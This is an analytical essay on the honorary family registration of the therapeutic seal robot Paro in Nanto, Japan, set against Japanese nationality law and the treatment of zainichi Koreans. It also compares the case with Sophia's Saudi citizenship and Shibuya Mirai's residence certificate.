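# Paro's koseki: the family registration of a robot seal in Japan and what it means for the legal status of AI

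## What did Nanto grant to Paro in 2010, and did it have legal force?

In November 2010 the city of Nanto, in Toyama prefecture in central Japan, reportedly issued a "special" koseki to Paro, a therapeutic robot in the shape of a baby harp seal. A koseki is Japan's official family register, which records births, marriages, parentage and nationality. Paro's listed 7 November 2010 as its date of birth and its inventor, the engineer Takanori Shibata, as its father. Jennifer Robertson, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, brought the case to readers outside Japan and cites it as a sign of how readily the country accommodates robots.

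Only Japanese nationals can have a koseki, so a valid one would have made Paro a Japanese national. Paro's was very probably not valid. Japanese towns had been issuing honorary papers to animals and cartoon characters for years, and Nanto's document looks like another example, though nobody seems to have published it.

Shibata, who was born in Nanto, has worked on animal robots since 1993 at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). According to AIST's *PARO Robots* (2019), Paro went on sale in Japan in 2005, in its eighth version, and the US Food and Drug Administration certified it as a medical device in 2009. The robot weighs about 2.7 kilograms and has sensors for touch, light, sound and balance. It responds by moving its neck, flippers and eyelids and playing recorded calls of real seal pups, and it can learn the name an owner gives it. Shibata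 writes in BBVA OpenMind's *Life Innovation with Therapeutic Robot, Paro* that most Japanese hospitals and nursing homes keep animals out for fear of bites, allergies and infection, so the robot stands in for a therapy animal, often for people with dementia.

### The koseki and the resident certificate

Under Article 6 of the Family Register Act, a municipality opens one koseki, or family register, for each married couple and any children who share their surname. A Japanese person who has no spouse, or whose spouse is foreign, shares a register with his or her children in the same way. A newborn therefore normally joins a parent's register instead of getting a separate one.

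Colin Jones, a law professor at Doshisha University in Kyoto who would like to see robots registered in a similar way, explains in *The Robot Koseki* (2018) that anyone with a koseki entry is Japanese and only Japanese people can have one. Nationality passes from parent to child, with minor exceptions for place of birth. To get an entry, a foreigner must naturalise, which means giving up any other nationality. Foreigners who marry a Japanese person without naturalising appear only as a marginal note in the spouse's register. The Ministry of Justice has authority over the system, and municipal offices do the daily work. Krogness (2014), in *Jus Koseki*, describes the koseki as central to Japanese government and society from the Taika Reforms of the seventh century until today.

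A great deal depends on having an entry. A marriage has no legal effect in Japan until the couple registers it. About 3,000 children a year go unregistered. According to Lughezzani, they can't get a passport or driver's licence as a result, and most can't get a bank account or phone plan. They also have trouble finding legal work and housing.

The resident certificate (jūminhyō) shows where a person lives and is a separate record from the family register (koseki). Much of the confusion about Paro comes from conflating the two. According to *Civil status and registers*, on the website Yosha Bunko, the family register is the basis of nationality, while the residence record establishes a person's actual address and, through it, a set of local rights and duties. The addresses need not match, since people may choose any address in the country as their registered domicile for the koseki, according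 to Brasor in *Japan family register*.

In 2010 foreign residents could have neither a koseki nor a resident certificate in their own name. An official at Saga City Hall explained in 2003 to Edward Crandall, a columnist for the newspaper *Saga Shimbun*, that city offices drew up resident certificates from the information in the koseki. Foreigners had no koseki, so the immigration authorities gave them a certificate of alien registration instead. Crandall (2003), in *Additional information on "Tama-Chan" and "Juuminhyou" Issue*, found this hard to defend, since a record of where people live has nothing to do with their nationality. Saga did let foreigners add their names to a Japanese spouse's certificate, but this did not help those who were unmarried.

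That changed in July 2012, when a revision of the residency law took effect and brought foreign residents into the same residence records as Japanese citizens. So when Nanto honoured Paro in 2010, a foreign taxpayer living in the city could not have obtained even an ordinary resident certificate. Today the comparison no longer applies to resident certificates, though foreign residents still have no koseki.

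### What the record of the grant amounts to

The evidence is thin. In July 2018, Robertson wrote in the Society for East Asian Anthropology's *Looking Ahead by Going Back* that Paro had received a koseki in 2010 with its inventor as "father" (her quotation marks). She called the gesture "gimmicky" and did not say who had issued the koseki.

The fullest news report is Kathleen McCoy's (2016), in *Research*, which covers a talk she gave at the University of Alaska Anchorage in February 2016 and gives the birth date as 7 November 2010. McCoy wrote that "the government" granted the koseki and declared Shibata the "legal father", whereas other accounts name the city of Nanto. "The government" may just be loose wording for the city, but an American reader would naturally take it to mean the national government, and no other evidence suggests that the national government was involved. McCoy also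 wrote that people born abroad cannot become Japanese citizens, which is wrong, as the naturalisation rules show. Whether that error was McCoy's or the speaker's, I would not rely on the word "legal" in the same article.

Shibata was the other keynote speaker at that conference, and McCoy records no objection from him. This is weak support, but it is the closest thing to confirmation from someone with first-hand knowledge. The Japan Society's review of Robertson's book is less helpful because it mentions family registers and special residency permits for Paro, Astro Boy and the cartoon cat Doraemon without specifying which of them received which.

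All of these accounts go back to Robertson. Searches in Japanese found no notice from the city and no report in the Toyama newspapers. Shibata's own presentations don't mention a koseki either. Shibata (2016), *Seal Robot, PARO as Neurological Therapeutic Medical Device for Dementia Patients*, has several slides on Nanto and its surroundings, including their woodcarving and 1,200-year-old papermaking. Shibata (2022), *アザラシ型ロボット「パロ」によるポーランドでのウクライナ避難民の心の支援について*, a talk on the use of Paro with Ukrainian refugees in Poland, covers prizes, a White House visit and *The Simpsons*. The omission suggests that he didn't see the grant as a great milestone, but it doesn't show that the grant never happened, since his audiences were mostly interested in therapy.

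The grant is still believable, because the date and the named father are specific details and Nanto had reasons to celebrate Paro. The robot's maker has its headquarters there. In *アザラシ型ロボット・パロによる認知症ケア*, Shibata, the inventor, describes trials of Paro in the city's hospital and home-care services, in which six of eleven patients no longer needed sleeping pills (he gives no comparison group). The mayor, Mikio Tanaka (2025), in *南砺市型 小規模多機能自治*, still lists robot production among the industries of the city, which has shrunk from 59,230 people at its founding merger to 45,669. Paro has fans in thirty countries, so it is good publicity for a shrinking city.

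The document may have been a koseki in name, or it may have been a special resident certificate (tokubetsu jūminhyō), the honorary paper that Japanese municipalities more often give out. Robertson consistently calls it a koseki. The entry for a father fits her wording, because a koseki records parentage, whereas a residence record is organised around a head of household. This is an inference from the reported contents, and checking the document itself would settle the question.

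It is also unclear which Paro the city meant. The birth date can't belong to the product line, which had been on sale for five years. It doesn't mark a new model either, since Shibata's later slides still listed the ninth generation as coming soon. The city may have picked out one machine, or it may have registered "Paro" as a character, the way a town adopts a mascot, and used the day of the ceremony as the birthday. A real koseki could not leave this open, because it identifies particular people, and by the time of those slides there were more than 2,000 Paros in Japan alone.

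### Tama-chan and Astro Boy

Two cases from 2003 show what such documents usually are. In February, Yokohama's Nishi ward gave a special resident certificate to Tama-chan, a popular wild seal that had been appearing in rivers around the city since August 2002.

Foreign residents were less pleased. Later that month, a group called the Friends of Tama-chan, which included the activist Arudou Debito, held a party on a Yokohama riverbank dressed in sea-lion costumes. They wanted the ward to show them the same regard it had shown Tama-chan, and on 24 February they took a formal request to the ward office. An official named Horie later telephoned Arudou and said the ward could do nothing because the registration law could only be changed at the national level. Arudou asked for that answer in writing.

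The head of the ward, Michinosuke Kimizuka, replied in a letter of 31 March, which Arudou translated and posted alongside Crandall's column. Kimizuka explained that the ward had made Tama-chan a "Special Resident" because it wanted a mascot for its campaign to clean up the Katabira River, and that the certificate was not "based upon the Basic Residency Records Law". He added that the law did not cover people with foreign citizenship, and conceded that as Japan became more international this might become "a big problem for our country". He admitted that the costumes had unsettled his staff, but said he had found the approach friendly.

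When challenged, the ward clearly acknowledged that it had used the name of a legal document for something outside the legal system. No comparable letter from Nanto is known, possibly because nobody asked for one.

Astro Boy, a fictional robot, is a closer match to Paro. Kyodo News reported in March 2003 that the city of Niiza, near Tokyo, would register him as a resident on 7 April, the date of his birth in the original story. The certificate would give the address of the local animation studio and list Professor Ochanomizu, the scientist of the series, as head of household. Niiza's mayor had asked for the registration himself and hoped the city would emulate Astro Boy's 100,000 horsepower. Paro's registration likewise involved a local connection, a birthday and a scientist in the role of parent. Nanto, however, used the form of the family register, which carries far more weight than a proof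 of address.

Municipalities have continued to make such gestures. In 2017 Tokyo's Shibuya ward made Shibuya Mirai, a chatbot with the persona of a seven-year-old boy, a resident as part of a project to make local government more approachable. Headlines called it a world first, and *Tokyo Artificial Intelligence 'Boy' Shibuya Mirai Becomes World's First AI Bot* (2017) describes the chatbot's status as "official residence" without mentioning whether the residency law was involved. Accounts of Paro's koseki abroad seem to have similarly kept the legal term but omitted that the registration was honorary.

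### Could a city enter a robot in the real register?

Suppose, though, that Nanto had meant it. Japanese law offers a few ways into the koseki, and Paro would have needed one of them.

The most obvious basis for Paro's entitlement is birth to a Japanese father, which is the one Robertson gave in the Alaska talk. But Jones notes that a koseki can reflect only the family relationships that the Civil Code provides for, and the relationship between an inventor and an invention is not one of them. The Code's rules on fatherhood depend on conception and birth. *Household Registration and Suffrage in Post World War II Japan* explains that the law presumed a husband to be the father of a child born more than 200 days after the wedding or within 300 days of the marriage's end. That rule cannot sensibly be applied to a machine. Article 6 does not mention robots, so this is an inference from what the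 rules are about, but a registrar or court seems unlikely to read "children" as including them.

Paro could not have been adopted either, even though some adoptions in Japan require only a form at the municipal office. Adoption creates rights and duties between two legal persons, meaning entities that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, and a robot is not one. Adoption would also not have settled Paro's nationality, because the law has separate rules on nationality when a Japanese parent adopts a foreigner. Naturalisation would have failed because Paro is not a legal person, and the decision would in any case have belonged to the Minister of Justice, not to the mayor of Nanto.

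The reported form of the document is also odd, because a separate koseki for a newborn with a named father doesn't fit Article 6. If Paro had legally been Shibata's child, the city should have added it to his family's register.

As far as the statutes show, Nanto had no authority to register Paro on its own. Municipalities keep the koseki on behalf of the Ministry of Justice under a national act, and nothing in that arrangement suggests that they may add new classes of registrant. Their discretion is limited even with the resident certificate, a less important document. When the city of Omura, in Nagasaki prefecture, let a same-sex couple appear on theirs as the equivalent of a common-law couple, a ministry in Tokyo objected, as Brasor recounts, although nobody disputed that the two residents were entitled to a certificate. Officials would have had more reason to object to a robot seal in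 the family register itself, yet there is no sign that anyone in Tokyo took notice.

There is also no sign that the special koseki changed how anyone treated Paro. A legal child can inherit from its father, and the father can't sell it, but Shibata has served as chief technology officer of the company that makes and sells Paros, about 7,500 of them by 2022. In slides he showed that year, he listed the robot's status in Japan as "welfare equipment" and "pet", and said care providers could claim a public subsidy of 50 to 75 per cent towards buying one.

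## What does Jennifer Robertson conclude from the case, and is she right?

Robertson concludes that Japan accepts a robot into the nation more readily than it accepts many of the people who already live there. If she means that Paro had a right to a koseki, she is wrong about the law. Her broader point, about whom Japanese officials feel comfortable welcoming, has better support and doesn't depend on the document being real.

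Robertson had developed most of her argument before she brought Paro into it. Her 2010 essay in The American Interest discusses the ageing population, robots and the reluctance to admit foreigners, but doesn't mention Paro. She wrote about the rights of robots and humans in a 2014 article, and again in the fifth chapter of *Robo sapiens japanicus* (2018), her book on Japanese robotics.

### Robots instead of immigrants

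Robertson's argument starts from demography. In 2010 Japan had a birth rate of about 1.3, and more than a fifth of its people were over 65. She cites a 1995 estimate that the country would need over 600,000 immigrants a year for fifty years to keep its labour force at 87.2 million. Politicians discouraged immigration and hoped to rely on robots instead. Other scholars support this part of her argument. *Social Robots in Elder Care* (Aronsson, 2020) reports that the government encourages the use of robots to relieve the shortage of care workers, and *Robots Instead of Immigrants* (Koudela, 2019) connects state support for robotics with restrictive immigration policy.

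Robertson's main evidence is Innovation 25, a plan describing life in Japan in 2025 that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's government published in February 2007. She wrote in 2010 that it set aside $26 billion over ten years for robot technology. Kathleen McCoy, reporting on the 2016 Alaska talk, wrote that Abe allocated $24 million for nursing and eldercare robots. The two figures may cover different things, but neither seems safe to quote without the budget documents.

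The plan came with an illustrated story about an imaginary family, the Inobes, whose name is short for the Japanese pronunciation of "innovation". Grandparents, parents and children live together while robots do the housework and look after the old and the young. The planners assumed that this help would make women more willing to marry, have children and live with their in-laws. Robertson sees an old-fashioned household with new machinery. Métraux (2019), reviewing her book in *Asian Ethnology*, quotes her remark that "Renovation 25" would be a more accurate title for the plan.

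Robertson next argues from the traditional Japanese household, the *ie*, which can adopt unrelated adults who will contribute to it or manage it better. McCoy reports her example of a childless couple who adopt a younger couple to continue the line. If outsiders can join a family by being useful to it, planners can imagine a robot joining in the same way. In her 2018 column for the Society for East Asian Anthropology, Robertson wrote that how humans and robots live together depends on "the manner of their bonding", regardless of their difference in species.

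Japan registers its nationals by family, so Robertson reasons that a robot belonging to a family can also belong to the nation. Paro is her example. She contrasts it with people who still have no koseki even though their families have lived in Japan for three or four generations.

### Zainichi Koreans and the family register

The largest such group is the zainichi Koreans, who moved to Japan or were taken there during colonial rule, and their descendants. Chapman (2011) explains in *No More 'Aliens'* that imperial Japan kept separate koseki for its outer territories, including Korea, and that the people on them were legally Japanese. By 1945 more than two million Koreans lived in Japan proper.

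After the war the authorities made former colonial subjects who stayed in Japan register as aliens, although at first they were still legally Japanese. On 28 April 1952 more than 600,000 of them lost Japanese nationality. Some 323,000 Koreans gained permanent residence after Japan's 1965 treaty with South Korea, and in 1982 the government created another category for the roughly 268,000 who remained. Since 1991 both groups have been "special permanent residents", who have a few privileges that other permanent residents lack but are not citizens. Most were born in Japan. Chapman adds that some discover they are in effect stateless only when they apply for a passport.

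Chapman also repeats stories of how absence from the register affected families. A Korean woman born in Japan had to show her landlord a marriage certificate to prove that she and her husband weren't "living in sin". A school would not accept a Chinese woman as her children's real mother. An American who had remarried after his wife's death found that his daughter, who hadn't started school, was officially the head of the household. Chapman thinks the 2012 reform of resident certificates should help such families, but schools and landlords may keep asking for the koseki out of habit. In a companion article, *Geographies of Self and Other* (2011), he argues that Japan's rulers have long used the koseki to police who counts as Japanese.

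Robertson's account of the human side of the comparison is solid, with the qualification that Zainichi Koreans can get a koseki by naturalising. By her own figures, about a third of some 900,000 had done so by 2014. The rest could apply, but they would have to give up any other nationality they hold.

### The survey evidence

Her evidence that ordinary Japanese would rather have a robot than a foreigner is harder to trace. In *The American Interest* she wrote that survey data from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) showed elderly people preferring robot carers to foreign ones, "after their own children". She cites an *Economist* article from December 2005, a 2008 Japanese book on humanoid robots and a 2007 chapter on Japan's trade strategy. None of these is a ministry survey, and she doesn't give the survey's question, sample or date. If the data come from those works, they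 date from 2008 or earlier, when hardly anyone in Japan had a robot carer to judge by.

The claim also grew. In 2014 Robertson wrote, without mentioning age, that nationwide surveys suggested Japanese citizens felt more comfortable living and working alongside robots than alongside foreign carers and migrant workers. McCoy's account of the 2016 talk refers to the elderly again and adds a new figure, that more than 80 per cent would like a robot carer of their own. McCoy gives no source for the figure, and it doesn't compare robots with foreigners, since someone who would like a robot carer might be just as happy with a foreign nurse. Her version also leaves out the children, whom old people had put first in the METI data.

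Šabanović (2014) cites cross-cultural studies that challenge the belief that the Japanese public is unusually accepting of robots. That doesn't refute the METI finding, because someone could be unenthusiastic about robots and still prefer them to foreign carers. But until someone finds the questionnaire, it is safer to say that Japanese politicians preferred robots to immigrants than that the Japanese public did.

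### "An avenue to citizenship"

Robertson made her strongest recorded claim about Paro in the Alaska talk, where she said that its Japanese father entitled it to a koseki, "confirming that robots have an avenue to citizenship".

Robertson's argument fails as law at the first step, because inventing a machine doesn't make a man its father under the Civil Code. She could make a better argument from Chapman, who points out that the modern koseki dates from 1872 and the nationality law only from 1899, and holds that entry in the register still determines who is legally Japanese. On that view, a city that enters a robot in the register arguably makes it Japanese, regardless of paternity. But the argument requires a real entry in the real register, and Nanto's document was very probably not one. Even a real entry for one seal wouldn't establish an avenue for robots in general.

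Robertson may have had doubts herself, since she used the word "gimmicky" in her 2018 column. But two sentences earlier she had described a koseki as "irrefutable proof" of citizenship, and it is hard to see how Paro's could be both gimmicky and irrefutable proof.

McCoy's report is mistaken in saying that the foreign-born cannot become citizens, and it also uses the wrong test, birthplace. A child born abroad to a Japanese parent can be Japanese, while most special permanent residents were born in Japan and are not Japanese. The mistake therefore leaves out the people the argument is about. In the talk, Robertson gave the example of a young Korean man who had married into a Japanese family and would appear only as an addendum on its register. That is right for as long as he keeps his Korean nationality. The error about citizenship is probably McCoy's, because two years earlier Robertson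 had described Arudou Debito, the activist from the Tama-chan protest, as a naturalised citizen.

No robot had civil rights. In 2010 Paro's manufacturer could put it in a box and sell it, while a Korean with special permanent residence could sign a lease in Nanto and take the landlord to court. Yet McCoy reports that the thought of a machine with more rights than a human being unsettled many in the audience, and Shibe and Tebble, in their Japan Society review of *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, take the book to describe rules of membership that "grant robots more civil rights than actual humans".

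### If the document was a joke

The cultural claim still holds, because it is about what officials do gladly and for whom. The foreigners who objected to Tama-chan's certificate in 2003 knew that it was honorary. Edward Crandall, the *Saga Shimbun* columnist, wrote in *Residency Certificates and Foreigners* that everyone understood the joke, but that foreigners found it hard to laugh when the law barred them from having a real certificate. The Japan Times' *Foreigners seek same rights as seal* (2003) reported that about 20 protesters wanted residence cards for long-term foreign residents, so that they could apply for driving licences and housing loans on the same terms as Japanese people.

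Robertson cites Chapman's 2008 article on the affair, "Tama-chan and Sealing Japanese Identity". According to Chapman's later summary, the protesters opposed a system that excluded long-term taxpayers because of their nationality but included a fellow "mammal".

A fair objection is that a ward office can issue a certificate for a seal at almost no cost, whereas registering foreign residents required a change in national law. No official in Yokohama or Nanto had to choose between registering a seal and registering a Korean. The two cases support the narrower conclusion that local officials could use the language of belonging for an animal or a machine without noticing how it would sound to neighbours who couldn't have the real document, as protesters in costume had to point out in Yokohama.

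Robertson's own explanation of the preference for robots fits this reading better than it fits her talk of citizenship. She wrote in 2010 that many Japanese, "especially the elderly and conservative politicians", prefer robots to foreign workers because robots bring no cultural differences and, unlike workers from elsewhere in East Asia, no wartime memories. Robots also don't ask for pensions or votes. Nanto could welcome Paro easily because doing so committed the city to nothing, which is a reason to doubt that robots were on their way to legal rights.

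The case is also a weak illustration of national policy. Nanto is one city with its own reasons for celebrating Paro, and it granted Paro's koseki while Abe was out of office. Yukio Hatoyama, a later prime minister, had supported the Innovation 25 plan, but nothing connects it to the ceremony in Toyama.

### Her critics

Reviewers have mostly accepted Robertson's claims about tradition. Mateja Kovacic, who has published on the history of Japanese robots, wrote in the Anthropology Book Forum that the book "firmly demonstrated" how robots in Japan reinforce the existing social order and even revive imperial ideas of family and society. Other reviewers object to how Robertson reaches her conclusions.

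Shibe and Tebble complain that Robertson challenges fixed ideas of identity but makes sweeping statements about "the Japanese" herself. They also wanted to hear from more people outside government. Borthwick (2020), reviewing *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* as a doctoral student at the University of Tokyo, thought she used Abe as a stand-in for the whole state and made Japanese politics look simpler and more top-down than it is. He counted only two sustained pieces of fieldwork in the book, a trial of a robotic exoskeleton and a visit to Wabot House, a robot research site.

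Both complaints have decent replies. Robertson wrote in 2018 that she had taken care not to reinforce the stereotype that Japanese people are obsessed with gadgets and prefer robots to human company. Borthwick concedes that anthropologists can't avoid generalising, and Shibe and Tebble credit Robertson with including Japanese critics of the government. A scholar who studies an official plan will also naturally spend much of her time on officials. Šabanović cites Robertson's earlier work to support a similar view, that government, industry and academia have worked to present robots as native to Japanese culture.

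Still, the complaint about generalising is justified. Robertson wrote in 2010 that "most Japanese seem to have no qualms" about a posthuman future, and she told Huang (2020), in *Jennifer Robertson on Roboticization in Japan*, that the Japanese aren't afraid of robots taking their jobs. A government's plans are poor evidence for claims about more than a hundred million people.

Some of Robertson's early expectations didn't last either. In 2010 she thought each Japanese household was likely to own at least one robot by 2016. By 2018 she was warning readers that most robots were still prototypes. In the interview with Huang, she named vacuum cleaners, toilets and bathtubs as the household robots people really use. A robotic bathtub can ease the work of a care home, but people are unlikely to regard it as a family member.

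### What later fieldwork adds

Researchers who have spent time with the people who build and own robots describe a less orderly picture. Berthin, in *Touch Future x ROBOT*, a thesis based on work with robot researchers and disabled activists, describes the reasons for robot research as "messy and multiple". This fits poorly with the idea that engineers carry out the state's vision of the family.

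*Living with Robots, Life with Robots* (Gray, 2026), a Stanford master's thesis, looks at Robot Friendly, a volunteer scheme that since 2020 has given blue stickers to shops and cafés that let customers bring in a robot. Its founder, Tomomi Ota, has lived with the humanoid robot Pepper since 2014, and more than sixty volunteer "ambassadors" now recruit new venues. One of them, a man of retirement age in Tokyo, told Gray that he couldn't imagine life without Sakura, his small wheeled companion robot. The scheme has drawn up three promises for humans and robots, one of which treats both as members of society.

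Part of this supports Robertson. Some owners do count robots as family, and an engineer at Waseda University told Gray that Japan had three ways to solve its population problem: more births, much more immigration, or robots. Robertson described almost exactly the same choice in 2010. The government also still has ambitions for robots in the home. The Waseda laboratory works under a state programme with a target date of 2050, and its researchers hope for a robot in every house.

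But the family feeling in Gray's account comes from owners, who express it by taking a robot out for coffee, which involves no register. The public has not always been welcoming, either. The ambassador remembered shops where robot owners met with disapproval. He also feared that humanoid robots might one day conquer people, though he trusted Sakura because she depended on him.

Gray acknowledges that the thesis's evidence leaves out elderly people in robot care, workers whose jobs robots may affect, and critics of the whole idea. The thesis also doesn't discuss the koseki or zainichi Koreans. It can therefore support Robertson on robots in the family and complicate her account of the state, but it can't be used to test her comparison between robots and foreign residents.

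## How does Paro's registration compare with Sophia's Saudi citizenship?

On 25 October 2017, seven years after Nanto honoured Paro, the Saudi government announced that Sophia, a humanoid robot from the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics, was now a citizen. Neither robot seems to have gained any rights. But the complaint that officials honour robots ahead of people has more force in the Saudi case, because the Saudi government had power over nationality and Nanto did not.

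### The announcement in Riyadh

Sophia has a lifelike face that its makers say they modelled on Audrey Hepburn, and by late 2017 it had appeared on American talk shows and at the United Nations. In Riyadh it was on a panel at the Future Investment Initiative, a conference hosted by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. The moderator, Andrew Ross Sorkin of CNBC, announced that the robot had "been awarded the first Saudi citizenship for a robot". Sophia then delivered a few lines thanking the kingdom and calling the honour historic.

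This account comes from the official press release, Business Wire's *Saudi Arabia First Country to Grant a Robot Citizenship* (2017). It quotes only Sorkin and the robot, and does not mention a decree, a passport or any rights. The Saudi information ministry's press centre also tweeted "Please welcome the newest Saudi: Sophia", which Makery's *The first robot citizen is a citizen of… Saudi Arabia* (2017) reproduces.

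Reporters who asked what the citizenship meant did not get an answer. According to *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship* (2017), by the German broadcaster DW, the ministry confirmed the grant but did not reply when DW asked about its benefits. Hanson Robotics had not answered a similar question when The World published *Saudi Arabia has a new citizen* on 1 November 2017. Later that month, Quartz reported that the company was still waiting for formal documents and for a discussion of what citizenship means for a robot.

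One account, The New Arab's *Sophia the 'Saudi' robot calls for women's rights* (December 2017), says that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman presented Sophia with a passport at the summit. This is probably a mistake, since the government's own press release doesn't mention it and the company was still waiting for papers weeks later.

The best evidence on what happened next comes from Thomas Riccio, a theatre director who wrote for the company's robots and was its creative director from 2018 to early 2019. According to his *Sophia Robot* (2021), the Saudis never defined the citizenship, and it has "no legal status" and no value beyond publicity. Nobody seems to have formally withdrawn it. Saudipedia, a Saudi online encyclopedia, still included the grant among the kingdom's achievements in robotics in late 2024, and Wikipedia's article *Sophia (robot)* still listed Saudi Arabia as the robot's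 country of citizenship in March 2026.

Riccio also writes that the stunt caught Hanson Robotics off guard, which is hard to reconcile with Sophia's reply. By his own account, the company's writers scripted and rehearsed the robot's conference appearances, and the reply in Riyadh named both the country and the honour. Someone had to supply those lines, so at least one person working with the robot probably knew about the honour, perhaps only minutes beforehand. Riccio rejoined the company after the event and may be repeating what colleagues told him.

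Saudi Arabia's motive is easier to establish. The day before it granted Sophia citizenship, the government announced Neom, a planned $500 billion business zone with a large role for robots. Kristian Coates Ulrichsen, a Middle East specialist at Rice University, told The World that the citizenship was a "public relations exercise" aimed at the technology investors the crown prince was courting. Even the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat calls it a "symbolic display" in *Saudi Arabia Grants First Ever Citizenship to a Robot*. The press release emphasized that Saudi Arabia was the first country to grant a robot citizenship. If Paro's special koseki had made it a Japanese national, Japan would have done so seven years earlier.

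### Saudi women and migrant workers

Saudi women objected within days. Hadeel Shaikh's four-year-old daughter had only a residency card, because the girl's father was Lebanese and Saudi women married to foreigners cannot pass on their citizenship. In Reuters' *Saudi women riled by robot with no hjiab* (2017), Shaikh said it "hit a sore spot that a robot has citizenship and my daughter doesn't". Moudi Aljohani, a Saudi feminist living in the United States, wondered on Twitter whether Sophia could leave the country without a male guardian's consent, which Saudi women could not do at the time.

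Ali al-Ahmed, director of the Institute for Gulf Affairs, objected that Saudi law does not let non-Muslims become citizens, and asked whether Sophia had converted to Islam. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Saudi Arabia denies women rights but makes robot a citizen* reports his remarks and adds that foreign workers make up a third of the population and that even families who have lived there for generations cannot get citizenship. The journalist Murtaza Hussain made the same point about workers under kafala, the sponsorship system for migrant labour, in a tweet quoted in The New Arab's *Robot Sophia has more rights than Saudi Arabia's migrant workers*.

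That headline goes too far, and so does ADHRB's *Saudi Arabia Grants Citizenship to a Robot*, in which the human rights group credits Sophia with rights and privileges that many women lack. No one had given Sophia any right it could use. Critics often mentioned its bare head. Riccio explains that the motors in the head overheat under a wig or scarf, but it is still fair to criticise the organisers for putting an uncovered female figure on stage in a country that required women to cover up.

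Shaikh's complaint still holds despite this correction because it was about the title. The government had publicly called a foreign company's product a Saudi while refusing to call a Saudi woman's child one. A title without rights would have done the girl little good, though, and Shaikh wanted her to have "all the privileges of her mum".

Hanson Robotics replied that the grant was a sign of progress. Its founder, David Hanson, said he saw "a push for progressive values" in Saudi Arabia and called Sophia "a big advocate for women's rights", according to Business Recorder's *Humanoid robot Sophia calls for women’s right in Saudi Arabia*. Ben Goertzel, then the company's chief scientist, argued that giving a robot rights seemed to be "correlated with increases rather than decreases in general human rights". He cited the decisions to let women drive and to let Jewish people work in the country,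 according to The Verge's *Sophia the robot’s co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017). This argument is weak because the driving decision came before Sophia's citizenship, and both could easily have been part of the same campaign to impress investors.

Riccio reports that the women who wrote Sophia's dialogue strongly objected to the citizenship and lobbied the company to give it back. The company didn't, and he suspects that the hope of Saudi investment was part of the reason. The writers instead gave the robot more to say about women's rights, racial equality and the environment. Riccio concedes that this had little effect in the world.

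Ryan Calo, an American scholar of robot law, thought Sophia's citizenship deserved less attention, and in Cato Unbound's *Much Ado about Robots* (2018) he advised readers to "note the ugly irony and move on". That is sensible advice for people drafting robot law, but it doesn't answer Shaikh's complaint about nationality law.

### A citizen with a script

Other critics thought the show misled the public about the machine. In January 2018 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared Sophia to a conjuring trick and called it "Potemkin AI" and "Wizard-of-Oz AI", according to Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*. He was reacting to a press interview with the robot, but his criticism applies at least as well to Riccio's scripted conference appearances.

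Goertzel answered that he had never pretended Sophia was close to human-level intelligence, and he was open about how it worked. For speeches, staff loaded a text in advance and the software matched facial expressions and pauses to it. For interviews, the robot usually ran as a chatbot that chose from pre-written responses. A third set-up ran the team's experimental AI software, which could answer simple questions such as whether a door was open. Riccio writes that about 90 per cent of Sophia's events were scripted at first, and that the team used the chatbot more later.

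Hanson, however, had told the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon that Sophia was "basically alive". Goertzel admitted to The Verge that he saw some benefit in the confusion. He expected human-level AI within five to ten years, so he thought it was a smaller error to believe it had already arrived than to believe it never would. This reads as a defence of leaving people with a false belief.

Riccio's better defence is that Sophia is a work of art and should be judged as a performance. Hanson Robotics describes the robot on its website as partly a "human-crafted science fiction character". But people at a play know that the lines are scripted, whereas the Saudi press release gave no hint of a script when it described Sophia as "smart and outspoken" and said it had "ably fielded" questions. The philosophers Jaana Parviainen and Mark Coeckelbergh go further and treat the robot's world tour as "political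 choreography" that helps build a market for social robots, according to Tampere University's *AI politics behind the Sophia robot's media performance*.

Nanto's gesture carried less of this risk, since Paro makes only seal noises and nobody staged a speech of thanks for it.

### Shibuya Mirai

Ten days after the Riyadh announcement, Tokyo's Shibuya ward gave a special resident certificate to Shibuya Mirai, the chatbot with the persona of a seven-year-old boy. Mirai has no body. People exchanged text messages with it on the Line app, and it could playfully edit selfies they sent. The ward had developed it with Microsoft and hoped it would help officials learn what residents thought.

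*AI 'boy' granted residency in central Tokyo* (AFP, 2017) calls the document the boy's "own special residence certificate". Yokohama had also used the word "special" for Tama-chan's honorary certificate. The fuller version of AFP's story in the Deccan Herald (2017) describes Mirai as perhaps the first AI bot in the world with a place on a "real-life local registry", but nothing reported about the certificate supports this. Shibuya's own text would settle the question, but most likely Mirai received the usual honorary certificate and AFP mistook it for an entry in the residents' register.

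| | Paro (2010) | Sophia (2017) | Shibuya Mirai (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who granted it | City of Nanto, reportedly | Saudi government | Shibuya ward, Tokyo |
| Legal basis | None found | None published | None reported |
| Modelled on | Family register | National citizenship | Residence record |
| Named as responsible | Takanori Shibata, as father | Nobody | Nobody, in press reports |
| Purpose | Probably local publicity | Attracting technology investors | Making local government approachable |
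| Practical effect | None known | Publicity, no known rights | None known beyond publicity |

### A family member or a citizen

Paro's document placed the robot in a family under a named father, while Sophia's title presented it as a citizen with no parent, guardian or owner. Hanson described himself that same month as "sort of a 'jealous father'" in UN News' *A robot’s ‘father’ discusses progress in artificial intelligence* (2017), but the Saudi release mentions his company only as the robot's builder.

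Family registration describes the robots more accurately than citizenship does, because both depended entirely on the people who made them. Sophia's makers wrote its opinions and hired it out for $30,000 to $50,000 an appearance. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist then at the University of Bath, dismissed the citizenship as "obviously bullshit" and worried about how the idea of "a citizen that you can buy" would affect people. The same objection could apply to Paro, which was registered as a son while Shibata's company was selling Paros by the thousand. A reader of Paro's register would at least learn whom to ask about the robot, although the register did not make Shibata legally answerable for anything.

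Neither grant specified which machine it covered. Hanson Robotics has since addressed this for Sophia, but Nanto apparently never has for Paro. A Hanson spokesperson told Quartz that Sophia was the "holistic entity and concept", so an identical second robot would not have a separate identity. The question was a practical one, since Riccio says four or five Sophias, with slightly different faces and bodies, were touring at once before the pandemic. It is hard to see how border control would handle a citizen that can be in several countries on the same day. Goertzel imagined someone 3D-printing robots with voting rights to swing an election, but under his company's definition, identical copies would presumably share one vote.

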